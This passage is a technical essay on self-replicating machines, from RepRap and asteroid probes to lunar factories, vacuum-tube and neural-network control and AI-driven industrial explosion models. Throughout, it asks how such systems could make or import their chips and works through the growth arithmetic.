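These experiments are close to von Neumann's lake of parts. They show that a machine can assemble a working copy of itself, but they provide little evidence about whether it could make the parts. Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian (2009) went somewhat further. They made a manipulator that handles modules of its own type, and also an electric motor, largely from raw materials and some basic manufacturing tools. A motor is much easier to make than a chip, but most self-copying machines have had to import their motors too.

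### RepRap, a printer that prints its own parts

RepRap divides the work the other way round, with the machine making parts and people assembling them. It is a 3D printer that builds objects from layers of melted plastic. In *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper* (2006), its inventor, the engineer Adrian Bowyer, hoped for a von Neumann universal constructor, a general-purpose manufacturing machine that could also reproduce itself.

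Bowyer didn't expect the printer to do this alone. Jones and colleagues pointed out that almost every living thing depends on other species, and they saw no reason for a machine on Earth to be more independent. They compared the printer to a flower, which gives nectar to the insects that help it reproduce. People would assemble new printers and get useful objects from them in return.

The RepRap team chose its printing method partly to make it easier for the machine to copy itself. It rejected methods that need a laser or inkjet heads because a printer was unlikely to be able to print those parts. Inkjet heads had the further problem that their manufacturers sometimes put chips in them to prevent refilling. A machine that cuts metal would have needed a massive cast base. The team also required any part RepRap couldn't make for itself to be cheap and widely available.

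The first production model, Darwin, dates from May 2007. It has a frame of threaded steel rods held together by plastic parts, which the team made on a commercial printer. Builders could buy most of the other parts, such as the rods, nuts and fibreboard, in a hardware shop. The main exceptions were the motors and electronics.

On 29 May 2008 the team finished a second machine using plastic parts that Darwin had printed, except for a belt tensioner, which the new machine printed for itself in about 20 minutes. The second machine worked as well as the first. Builders can adjust each new machine with screws, so errors don't accumulate from one generation to the next, but the builders need measuring tools that RepRap doesn't make.

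How much of itself RepRap makes depends on how one counts:

| What is counted | Share that RepRap prints |
|---|---|
| All parts, including nuts, bolts and washers | 13% |
| Parts other than nuts, bolts and washers | 48% |
| The same, in machines with simpler bearings | 57% |

Jones and colleagues take the first two figures from Edward Sells's doctoral thesis on the printer's design, *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*. The two are consistent, because nuts, bolts and washers make up 73% of the parts, and 48% of the remaining 27% is 13% of the total. RepRap's website gives 70% but doesn't explain how the project counted.

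All these figures are counts of parts, so a plastic bracket counts as much as an electric motor. The printed share is lower by weight. The second model, Mendel, weighs 7 kg and has about 1.1 litres of printed parts. If those are solid PLA, the plastic used in the first copy, they weigh about 1.4 kg, or a fifth of the machine.

RepRap therefore differs in more than size from the factory that Friedman or O'Neill had in mind. It imports steel rods because steel is cheap on Earth, and prints light plastic parts because it can. A lunar factory would have to do nearly the opposite, but both would import their chips. RepRap's smallest printed features are about 1.5 mm across, 750 times the usual feature size on a chip in 1985. The project has experimented with printing circuitry, and another version of RepRap's page says future models will do this, "though not their electronic chips"; transistors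 would come later.

Later designs often gave up some self-copying for a better machine. The team printed most of the structure of an early version of the mechanism that feeds plastic to the nozzle. Mendel's version has one printed part, and presses the plastic between a bought motor's shaft and a bought ball bearing. Mendel also uses more ball bearings elsewhere for sturdiness. Some users replaced them with plain bearings, which raised the printed share to 57%. Builders could also have glued the machine together instead of bolting it, but it would have been harder to repair.

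The companies MakerBot and Bits From Bytes sold printers with laser-cut frames. These printers could make all the printed parts for a RepRap, but only a small share of their own parts. This presumably didn't matter to most buyers, because they wanted a printer and could buy a second one if they needed it.

### A probe that carries its own electronics

Choosing which parts to carry and which to make matters more for a spacecraft, because it can't buy parts along the way. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a design for a small probe that would mine asteroids and build copies of itself. It would carry chips, sensors, radios, wiring and solar cells from Earth, and make structures, antennas and mechanical parts.

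The probe would print with "metal clay", a mixture of metal powder and an organic binder, which it would heat to remove the binder and fuse the metal. Metallic asteroids could supply the powder and carbon-rich ones the binder. Borgue and Hein rejected printing the solar cells and electronics because the printers for those weigh over 100 kg, compared with 5 kg for the metal-clay printer, and would be very hard to copy.

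Borgue and Hein estimate that the probe could make about 70% of its own mass. In their breakdown the share is 67%, with 47 kg that it can make and 23 kg that it can't. Each copy would use 23 kg of electronics and other parts stored on board, and copying would stop when these ran out.

They calculate that launching this probe would become cheaper than launching ordinary ones after about 17 copies. But an ordinary probe, without the mining and printing equipment, would weigh only 25 kg, so each copy saves 2 kg of launch mass. The first self-copying probe weighs 45 kg more than an ordinary one, so on these masses it would take 22 or 23 copies to break even. The store for even 17 copies would weigh 391 kg, more than five times as much as the probe that has to carry it from asteroid to asteroid.

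A small improvement would help a lot. Borgue and Hein estimate that a probe that made 75% of its mass would break even after 7 copies, and one that made 90% would break even after 4. These figures cover only launch costs, and a self-copying probe would probably cost more to develop. The design also shows a limit to Friedman's argument, because importing the electronics saves little when they make up most of the machine.

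### Ten doublings

The main objection to importing chips is that imports have to grow as fast as the number of factories. If the industry grows exponentially, it would soon need a very large, perhaps impossible, number of rockets to deliver the chips.

To see how serious this is, suppose a 100-ton factory keeps doubling, and compare two versions. In one, each copy needs 4 tons of imports, which is the 96% closure from earlier studies of space manufacturing. In the other, the factory makes everything but its chips, and each copy needs 10 kg of them. After n doublings there are 2ⁿ factories, and the imports have supplied 2ⁿ − 1 copies:

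| Doublings | Factories | Total mass (tons) | Imports at 4 tons a copy (tons) | Imports at 10 kg a copy (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,600 | 60 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 128 | 12,800 | 508 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 4,092 | 10.23 |

The objection is correct about how fast imports grow, since the tenth doubling needs slightly more than the first nine together. But in the second version, about 10 tons of chips are enough for over 100,000 tons of machinery.

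*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) uses a typical price of $10,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit and assumes that landing one kilogram on the Moon requires launching about four. At $40,000 per landed kilogram, the chips in the last column would cost about $410 million to deliver, and the 4-ton imports about $164 billion. Cheaper rockets would reduce both figures but not the 400-to-1 ratio between them. For the first ten doublings, then, it matters much more whether the factory can make its motors, bearings and wiring than whether it can make its chips.

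But after another ten doublings, the system would have about a million factories and would have imported more than 10,000 tons of chips. At some point the supplier can't keep up. If it can deliver S kilograms of chips a year and each copy needs v kilograms, the system can add at most S/v copies a year, however fast its factories work. With one ton of chips a year and 10 kg a copy, that is 100 factories a year. A system that doubles every year would reach this limit at its eighth doubling, which would require 128 new factories. From then on, it could add only 100 a year. The supplier could also stop the growth by withholding the chips.

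Jones and colleagues count four RepRap machines at the start of 2008 and estimate about 4,500 two and a half years later, which is about ten doublings, or one every three months. The estimate includes printers that can make parts for a RepRap but not parts for themselves. It is based partly on sales of electronics kits, which showed that there were at least 3,000 machines. They couldn't tell how many machines had parts made by another RepRap, so this is not a measurement of self-replication. Demand for imported electronics still grew with the number of machines, but the electronics industry was so much larger that the added demand evidently didn't matter.

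In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), the engineer Carl Feynman proposes the "Autofac", a metal box about a metre across that contains robot arms and small machine tools. It would weigh 50 kg and copy itself in five weeks from steel castings and other supplies. To get this time, Feynman estimates that a machinist would need a year to build another machine shop. He divides the year by five because the tools are a fifth of normal size, then by four because the machine never rests, and doubles the result because the machine is clumsy.

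Each copy would need a "starter pack" of about 1 kg of parts that aren't steel, including all the electronics. A year is enough for ten doublings, so one Autofac would become about a thousand and use up a ton of starter packs. Two years later Feynman would have a billion Autofacs, which would take a million tons of packs. The last doubling alone would need half a billion packs in five weeks, or about 165 per second.

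The starter packs also leave out the chips in the distant data centre that would run most of an Autofac's control software. That data centre would have to grow as well, even if the machines shared it efficiently. One commenter on Feynman's essay objected that he underestimated how much of the work goes into the starter pack compared with the steel. Feynman answered that he had worked out the proportions from the whole US economy, but agreed that the starter pack is worth far more per kilogram. For machines on Earth, value seems a better measure of imports than weight, since hardly anyone would build a chip plant to save on shipping.

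### Importing chips first and making them later

Metzger and colleagues accept both Friedman's argument and the objection to it. Their lunar industry would start with imported chips and switch to making its own before the imports became too expensive. They reject the term "self-replicator" for it because each generation of machines would build something different from itself.

The first generation would weigh about 7.7 tons, including excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people would control from Earth. The listed electronics come to about 390 kg, or 5% of the total. These machines wouldn't be able to copy themselves. They would build a cruder second generation out of poor alloys, 2.5 times as heavy for the same work, and the industry would then improve step by step:

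| Generation | Source of electronics |
|---|---|
| 1 | Arrive inside finished machines from Earth |
| 2 | Imported in complete boxes, later with some simple local components |
| 3 | Circuit boards made on the Moon, chips imported |
| 4 | Chips still imported while the industry builds lithography machines |
| 5 | Chips made on the Moon |
| 6 | Everything made on the Moon |

At the model's highest production rate, the lunar industry would receive a total of 41 tons from Earth and grow to as much as 40,000 tons. If 5% of that final mass were imported electronics, as in the first generation, about 2,000 tons would have to come from Earth. At half that production rate, the industry would need only 12 tons from Earth but would reach only 156 tons by the end. In the model, imports grow exponentially if the industry never makes its own chips, even if it makes all its other electronics.

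They also have a good answer to the problem of copying a chip plant at every site. One laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon and send them wherever robots or machines needed them. A plant that is far too heavy for one 100-ton factory might be a small part of a 40,000-ton industry. It would still have to expand as the industry grew, but it could add equipment in one place, and the industry would need only one set of dust-free buildings at first. The third generation would make 80 tons of construction equipment for this purpose.

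The plan is much less convincing about lithography machines. Metzger and colleagues don't list the parts of one or estimate its weight. They expect that after a couple of decades of progress, robots will build them on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. People on Earth use thousands of specialised parts from other factories, so even very capable robots would need those factories too.

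The model also assumes the date when imports end rather than calculating it. Metzger and colleagues set targets for the share of electronics made on the Moon, starting at 90% in the third generation and rising to 95%, 99% and finally 100%. If the industry missed a target, they would slow its growth to keep imports affordable. That would work for a while, and it makes the plan safer than one that needs a chip plant from the start. The plan also doesn't require modern chips. The first chips made on the Moon would have fewer transistors than those from Earth, and the machines would have to be simple enough to work with them.

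## Replacing chips with simpler electronics

Metzger and colleagues expected the first chips made on the Moon to be simple, but even simple chips need a fab. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, wants to avoid chips by designing a self-replicating lunar machine around electronics that it could make from the same few materials as its other parts.

### Motors and vacuum tubes

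Ellery notes that rovers, drills, lathes, robot arms and 3D printers all consist largely of electric motors in different arrangements, plus something to control them. In his 2016 paper *Are self replicating machines feasible*, he argued that printing both motors and control electronics would show that a 3D printer could be a universal constructor. A machine that could make both could make most other machines, including another printer.

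For the electronics, he chose vacuum tubes, which computers used as switches before transistors. A heated tungsten cathode gives off electrons inside an evacuated glass or ceramic case, and a nickel anode attracts them. A nickel grid between the two controls the current, so the tube can work as a switch or an amplifier. The wiring is Kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. Ordinary tools can shape all these parts, and the Moon supplies the vacuum.

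*Engineering a lunar photolithoautotroph to thrive on the moon* (Ellery, 2018) lists nine materials for the whole machine: iron, silicon, nickel, cobalt, tungsten, selenium, silica glass, silicone plastic and water. They contain nine elements, half the NASA team's 18, although making the glass may also take hydrochloric acid. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* proposes only two printing processes, one that melts plastic and one that melts metal with an electron beam.

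Ellery also wants each kind of part to do several jobs. A motor attached to a heavy wheel can store energy, and a vacuum tube can turn concentrated sunlight into electricity at about 5 to 20% efficiency. His computer memory uses magnetic cores, which are small rings threaded with wires and need much the same materials as a motor. In the convergence argument, this reuse lowers the average number of new kinds of part each machine needs.

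### Ellery's case against lunar chips

Ellery thinks making solid-state electronics, which include silicon chips, would be "virtually impossible on the moon", according to the trade press article *Researchers Developing Self-Replicating 3D Printers for the Moon*. Ellery's paper *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources for In-Situ Artificial Intelligence Applications* gives five reasons: the Moon has little of the usual reagents, chipmaking needs tightly controlled conditions, it also needs extreme temperatures, the plants are extremely expensive, and the finished chips cope badly with lunar radiation and temperature swings.

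The points about controlled conditions and expensive plants are strong. NASA's team left open how a factory would copy its chipmaking machines, and vacuum tubes avoid that problem.

Ellery's other reasons for avoiding chips are weaker. Spacecraft on the Moon already use chips with suitable protection. His objection to high temperatures also applies to his own design, since the fused silica he prefers for tubes needs about 2,000 °C, while silicon melts at about 1,410 °C. Ellery (2022), in *Neural Computational Architectures from In-Situ Resources for Planetary Exploration*, adds that the Moon lacks dopants. But his table of lunar elements lists phosphorus, a standard dopant, as 0.6% of one type of lunar material, and NASA's team expected to get 4 kg of boron, another dopant, from 4,000 tons of soil.

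Tungsten is scarcer than either. The same 4,000 tons of soil would contain about 1.5 kg, at the 370 parts per billion in Ellery's table. He plans to get tungsten from nickel-iron meteorites instead. He thinks some craters may hold large deposits of meteorite metal, but he names its availability as one of the plan's two main uncertainties. The cathodes need little tungsten, but he also wants it for tool steel, which is 9 to 18% tungsten.

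### A small processor that fills a flat

The main drawback of vacuum tubes is their size. Ellery's example is ENIAC, an American computer from the 1940s, which had almost 17,500 tubes, weighed over 25 tons, covered nearly 170 square metres and used 150 kilowatts. Each tube, with its share of the resistors, wiring and cabinets, accounted for about 1.4 kg, 8.6 watts and 0.01 square metres.

These ratios give a rough estimate for a much smaller computer. Ellery mentions the 8051, a modest processor for controlling equipment, which has 2,200 logic gates. At two tubes per gate, it would need 4,400 tubes. At ENIAC's ratios, it would weigh 6.3 tons, use 38 kilowatts and cover 43 square metres. In a room 2.5 metres high, it would take up about 107 cubic metres. The silicon version weighs a few grams and typically uses less than a watt.

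NASA's 100-ton seed could have powered one vacuum-tube processor with about 2% of its 1.7 megawatts, but it couldn't have put one in every robot. Even if later tubes, which were much smaller than ENIAC's, cut the processor's weight tenfold, it would still weigh about 630 kg, while a prototype mining rover described by Ellery weighs 32 kg. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (Ellery, 2024) also measures closure by the ratio of a system's physical output to its inputs, which heavy processors would lower.

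A tube processor would also be slow and need frequent repairs. ENIAC could do about 5,000 additions a second. If tubes lasted 100,000 hours on average, or more than 11 years, a processor with 4,400 tubes would lose one about every 23 hours. The factory would have to find and replace the failed tubes in all its processors.

Engineers are developing microscopic vacuum tubes, but their electrodes have to be less than about 200 nanometres apart for the tubes to work in air. Making these tubes would require the kind of precise patterning that Ellery wanted to avoid by choosing vacuum tubes.

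### Neural networks instead of processors

Ellery accepts that a lunar computer like ENIAC is infeasible. He proposes analogue neural networks, circuits that calculate with continuously varying voltages. Each artificial neuron computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the x's are its inputs, the w's are weights that set how much each input counts, and f is a simple function such as a threshold. In hardware, a resistor can represent each weight. The circuit doesn't fetch instructions from memory, because its wiring and resistors are the program. In *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022), the design uses magnetic core memory to direct a 3D printer, which prints the networks.

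Ellery argues that a neural network's complexity grows only with the logarithm of the task's complexity, whereas a digital circuit's grows exponentially. The theorem he cites doesn't support this. It states that a neural network can compute whatever a circuit of z gates in d layers computes, using on the order of z^(1+ε) neurons in d/(ε log z) layers, for any ε above zero. This reduces the number of layers, but not the number of parts. For a circuit with 2,200 gates and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 4,750 neurons, ignoring constant factors. That is only an upper limit, but it gives no reason to expect that a neural network would need fewer parts.

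He also cites a proof that nine neurons are enough to build a universal computer. The proof assumes neurons can hold numbers with unlimited precision, so a single voltage could encode an entire memory. If a real circuit can distinguish 100 voltage levels, each neuron holds fewer than 7 bits, and nine hold about 60.

Ellery's plan makes more sense for simple tasks. A lathe controller, for example, might measure vibration and adjust the tool's speed and depth of cut. He cites neural networks that other engineers have used for turning, chemical processing and robot arms. He doesn't need a general-purpose processor for tasks that a small, fixed circuit can handle.

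The neuron he adapted uses four operational amplifiers, two diodes, seven resistors and a capacitor. If each amplifier takes two tubes, a neuron takes eight. ENIAC's ratios then give these estimates:

| Circuit | Tubes | Power (kW) | Mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200-gate processor | 4,400 | 38 | 6.3 |
| 302-neuron network | 2,416 | 21 | 3.5 |
| 12-neuron network | 96 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| 2-neuron network | 16 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

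Ellery suggests that 302 neurons, the number in a common laboratory roundworm, may be the minimum for adaptive behaviour. A network of that size would need more than half as many tubes as the processor. A network of a dozen neurons would be practical for a stationary furnace or lathe, even with 1940s tubes.

### What Ellery has built

Vacuum tubes can control a simple robot. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes two robots that the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built in 1948 and 1949, each with two tubes as its "nervous system". The robots could explore, avoid obstacles, and move towards or away from light.

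Ellery's rovers have done less, and their circuits used transistors. In one experiment, a two-neuron circuit with fixed weights steered a small desktop robot around obstacles. In another, his team built a network that could learn, with two neurons in its hidden layer and two in its output layer. The circuit calculated the errors, but people adjusted the weights by hand. The rover learned to avoid obstacles, with an Arduino, a small commercial computer board, driving its motors.

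Ellery also simulated a trainable network with vacuum tubes. Each part worked separately, but the complete network failed to update its weights. He suspected the variable resistors, which used two tubes each. His 2018 paper lists 3D printing the tubes as future work. In 2022 he planned to build the rover's circuits first with transistors, then with tubes, and finally to print them.

Ellery's team built a larger route-finding network only in software. It had five inputs and 12 neurons, and the team trained it on 1,000 scenarios in which a person showed the right direction. In the tests, the simulated rover reached all three goals, though it swayed on the way. Ellery expected the network to cope with other arrangements of rocks but hadn't tested this.

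Motors have progressed further. In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020), Ellery calls printing them from basic materials the key to the whole machine. By 2018 his team had printed only motor cores, made of plastic mixed with iron powder. It later used 3D printing to make a working motor, but the coils performed poorly. Fabbaloo's *MIT Engineers 3D Print Fully Functional Electric Motor* (2026) reports that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have also printed a motor, using a machine that handles four materials.

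Getting materials from lunar soil is also becoming more realistic. Ellery (2025), in *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon*, reports that his laboratory has turned imitation lunar soil into aluminium wire for 3D printing. He has also made a motor, but he hasn't shown how to turn soil into a working vacuum tube, let alone a tube-controlled machine that can make more tubes.

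### Mechanical and printed logic

Some machines need no electronics. Jensen (2023), in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, describes four robots, called spiders, that would turn an asteroid into the frame of a space station. In his simulation, the initial four spiders grow in number to 3,000 in 12 years, and more than 23,500 other pieces of equipment are built. Mechanical programs control this other equipment, which uses 18th- and 19th-century technology to repeat simple tasks.

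Only the spiders and their base station have advanced processors, so about 89% of the machines would have none. Jensen would ship several thousand circuit modules from Earth and make the spiders' legs, frames and covers from asteroid material. The most capable machines would therefore still depend on imported parts. Growing from four spiders to 3,000 takes fewer than ten doublings, and importing chips is still cheap at that scale.

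Jensen's plan needs fewer imported chips because it separates routine work from work that requires judgement. A cam or a punched card can repeat a movement indefinitely, but it can't detect when a rock has jammed the crusher. The spiders would have to notice and fix such problems for a much larger number of simple machines.

Engineers are also still developing mechanical computers. *Topology-defined computation in knitted textiles* (2026) notes that these are slower and bulkier than electronic computers but can work without a power supply and tolerate heat and radiation. They usually store a bit as one of two stable positions of a flexible part, which must have the right shape and stiffness. The knitted version avoids this requirement because its logic gates depend only on how a single yarn loops through itself. That would suit a factory whose parts are imprecise, although the knitted gates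 would still be much slower than transistors.

Printed electronics are another possibility. *Semiconductor-free, monolithically 3D-printed logic gates and resettable fuses* (Cañada and Velásquez-García, 2024) describes working logic gates made at MIT with standard 3D printers. In these devices, a current heats a conductive plastic, which expands and conducts less well, according to Hackaday's *MIT demonstrates fully 3D printed active electronic components* (2025). Hackaday also says they are much bigger than semiconductor devices and perform much worse. According to MIT, they could regulate the speed of a motor, but Velásquez-García says his team "cannot compete with silicon".

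A switch that has to warm up and cool down is slow. If it took one second to change state, a calculation with 1,000 steps in sequence would take almost 17 minutes. Some delay would be acceptable when controlling a furnace that heats up over several hours, but not when controlling a robot arm. The plastic would also be hard to make on the Moon, where carbon is scarce.

*3D Printed Control and Actuation for Distributed Manufacturing and Self-Replication*, a 2025 preprint, describes the most complete printed system so far. It reports a 3D printer that makes motors, solenoids (coils that pull a metal rod), control elements and memory, which goes well beyond RepRap's plastic brackets. The printed motor performs about as well as commercial ones. The mechanical memory stores 1,639 bits per gram, and a magnetic version still in development could in theory store 5,468.

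Those densities are enough for a short program, but NASA's seed needed 272 billion bits, which would take 166 tons of the mechanical memory or 50 tons of the magnetic kind. Ellery's magnetic cores have a similar problem because each stores one bit. If a core weighed a tenth of a milligram, 272 billion of them would weigh 27 tons without the wires. His machine might need a shorter description than NASA's because it has fewer kinds of parts, but it would still have to store and copy that description.

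### Where the intelligence would come from

A factory also has to plan its work, inspect parts, find faults and repair machines that break unexpectedly. NASA's team gave these tasks to a central computer. Engineers today would probably use AI, but the kind of electronics Ellery proposes is far from capable of running it.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that current models far surpass, has 175 billion parameters, mostly weights like those in Ellery's networks. To produce one word or part of a word, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 350 billion operations. At 5,000 operations a second, ENIAC's speed for additions, this would take about 2.2 years.

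Analogue circuits avoid the wait by doing the operations simultaneously, but they need separate hardware for every neuron. A robot's network with only 1 billion parameters and 2,000 inputs per neuron would have 500,000 neurons. At eight tubes per neuron, it would need 4 million tubes. At ENIAC's ratios, these would weigh about 5,700 tons and use 34 megawatts, 20 times the NASA seed's total supply. Even if each tube used a tenth of the power, one robot's network would need twice as much as the seed could provide. The network would also need a billion resistors, so a factory with a year to make them would have to produce 32 a second.

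Ellery's main answer is for engineers to train each network in software before the factory builds it with fixed weights. He accepts that such a network can't learn during operation, because circuits for learning would make the hardware much larger. But he also writes that hardware neurons need adjustable weights, since simulations never match reality exactly. In either case, the training would require powerful conventional computers, which need chips.

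In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) discusses the larger intelligence that a self-replicating space probe would need. He thinks language models are poorly suited to the physical world because they don't learn by sensing and moving. He prefers systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning and connect their symbols to real objects. The AI would have to be capable enough to run the probe but constrained enough not to cause harm. His preferred kind of AI would also need a lot of memory and computation, and his work on vacuum tubes doesn't show how a probe could build the hardware for it.

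Ellery's design offers a plausible way for a factory to make controllers for its furnaces and lathes, but no way to make a computer that could run the factory. For a factory on the Moon, that computer could stay on Earth. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel from Earth to the Moon and back, so an AI on Earth could plan the work and diagnose faults while local circuits handled anything that needed a quicker response. The factory could then operate without importing chips, although its data centre on Earth, like the Autofac's, would have to grow with it.

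## Copying the whole industrial economy

A lunar factory run from a data centre on Earth is part of a larger system that includes the fabs supplying the data centre. The fourth answer is to copy that whole system. George Friedman's existence proof suggests that this is possible, since the world's factories already make more factories, including fabs. In terms of the convergence argument, the list of parts has already converged.

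This system depends on human labour, however. Freitas and Merkle count it as self-replicating regardless of who controls it. They also consider the objection that it would soon stop if people didn't have children. They reply that future medicine might end ageing, so a population without children could run the factories indefinitely.

In practice, though, factories can't multiply faster than the people who work in them unless each worker does more, and it takes about 20 years to raise and train a worker.

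Robots already do some of this work. In 1981 the Japanese company Fanuc opened a plant where robots made other robots, with a planned staff of only 100 supervisors. According to Freitas and Merkle, it lost money and closed, but Fanuc opened a new plant in 1998 in which a two-armed robot assembles smaller ones. These robots still depend on supplied parts, and to end that dependence, machines would have to replace people throughout the supply chain.

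### Three stages of an industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the whole industrial economy might be copied. The title refers to accelerating growth in which AI-directed robots build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar call the essay a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them work, advise them, and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make individual workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive. They also guess that office workers switching to manual jobs would double the workforce. Multiplying these gives a factor of 12, which they round to 10. This gain happens only once,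 because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

In the second stage, robots and other machines take over all physical work, including making more robots. Labour then becomes another product of the economy, like steel, and the economy can use its output to make more of everything it needs to grow.

Davidson and Hadshar imagine many kinds of machine in many factories, making parts for one another. They expect the whole collection to replicate, not any single robot. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but later ones would probably have other shapes. Their third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines would do the building.

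### How quickly robots and factories could double

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate the initial doubling time, which is the time the system takes to double its productive capacity. Both methods assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it.

The first method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Davidson and Hadshar print both figures as billions, and print their formula upside down.) If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, replacing the original stock would take

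5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

This leaves out compounding, since new factories could start producing before the two years were up. With continuous reinvestment, the stock would grow at 2.6/5.4 ≈ 0.48 a year and double in ln 2 / 0.48 ≈ 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar use the two-year figure and suppose AI management makes the factories two to four times as productive, which shortens the doubling time to between six months and a year.

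One weakness of this method is that value added excludes the materials and electricity that manufacturers buy. The mines and power stations that supply manufacturers would have to double too, and they need a lot of equipment relative to their output. Some manufacturing output would also have to replace worn-out machines.

The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. A simple version gives about five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this to between one and two years to allow for complications, then halve it because AI would replace the human planning and design that now make up part of a robot's cost. They put less weight on this method.

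The final estimate of the doubling time is about a year in the essay's main text and "a few years" in its appendix. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, and the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

Growth would then speed up as robots became easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar base this on learning curves, which relate the cost of a product to how much of it has ever been made. They found no trustworthy data for robots, so they use data from other industries. Cumulative production has to double 1 to 2.5 times to halve the cost in hardware industries, 1 to 10 times in chemicals, and 3 times in the economy as a whole. If a robot takes half as much effort to make, the same industry can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. They expect the growth rate to double after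 every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

The number chosen makes a large difference. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one is shorter by a constant factor:

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for the first ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 15 weeks |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 6.5 weeks |
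| 1 | 2.0 years | 17 hours |

On paper, the robots in each of the last three rows would double infinitely many times within a few years, so the curves must fail at some point. Davidson and Hadshar follow them until humanoid robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, enough for about 100 trillion robots. Doubling would then take a few days on their conservative assumptions, a few hours on their middle ones, and less than a second on their aggressive ones. They don't rely on the shortest times, and suggest a minimum doubling time of days or weeks because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

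In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader asked why biology should limit how fast robots could reproduce. One of the two writers agreed that it was wrong to call the biological figure an upper bound, but said it was unclear whether fruit flies could rebuild an economy. Another reader thought a superintelligent AI would need fewer doublings to halve the cost, because it would learn more from each robot. The reply was that learning ten times as much per robot would bring a sudden one-time gain, after which costs would follow the same curve as before. That seems right if the AI's advantage stays constant, but not if the AI keeps improving.

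Davidson and Hadshar say little about chips and don't discuss fabs. They mention that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubles about every two years, and that an industrial explosion would supply more computing power for AI. Their learning curves also include Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. For this curve, the cost halves with only 0.2 doublings of cumulative research spending, rather than of chips produced, a figure they call an outlier. It measures the falling cost of computing and doesn't show how quickly anyone could build a second fab.

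They treat chips, then, as one product among many. They come closest to the problem when they caution that some type of equipment might have a worse learning curve than robots. If nothing could replace that equipment, it would hold back everything else.

### Growth rates from the accounts of every industry

A more detailed estimate should include the mines, power stations and chip plants. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables in his essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). These tables record what each industry buys from every other. They cover 398 sectors, and Binder adds one for robots and one for computing.

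John von Neumann, who designed the kinematic machine, also worked out how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. In Binder's version, the output of all the sectors has to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each sector's annual output. Ax is what the sectors use up in production, such as the steel in a car. Dx replaces equipment that wears out. B is the equipment each sector needs per unit of annual output, so gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The answer is the g for which some mix of outputs, none of them negative, satisfies the equation.

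Suppose an economy with a single sector produces $100 of goods a year using $100 of equipment. If it uses up $40 of the goods in production and needs $10 to replace worn-out equipment, it has $50 left for expansion. It then grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in about 17 months.

Binder assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 and replaces about four people by working almost all the time. For computing, he uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips does about 30 times that. People work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so one server running continuously could replace about 130 of them. Including its share of the data centre, the server costs $425,000, or about $3,300 per worker replaced.

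These are the results for factories that run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance, and for factories that never stop. Each row adds a further cost to those above it:

| Costs included | Doubling time with maintenance stops (months) | Doubling time without stops (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much equipment | 12 | 7 |
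| Construction and delivery delays | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 26 | 15 |

In an economy growing this fast, machinery makes up 17.1% of output, compared with 1.1% today, and electronics makes up 6.4%, also compared with 1.1%. Robots make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

Binder (2026) overstates the case in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* by writing that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. In the tables of the earlier series, making both ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. A tenfold increase is also not an extreme case, since the plausible range around Carlsmith's estimate covers four orders of magnitude. But an economy that doubled every 18 months would still grow far faster than any economy today.

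These figures are based on the production methods of 2017. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets those methods change and estimates doubling times of four to eight months. Automated firms wouldn't need offices or staff lunches, and they could build cheaper equipment that wore out sooner. They could also return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery, which makes sense when labour is cheap. A steel mill in 1947, for example, employed more people but used less equipment per ton of steel.

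This last change helps less with chips. Binder treats each year's economy as an island that can trade some goods with the others, and only the 2017 island can make robots and computers. An automated economy might revive the steelmaking of 1947, but it could not do the same for chipmaking because there was no chip industry then.

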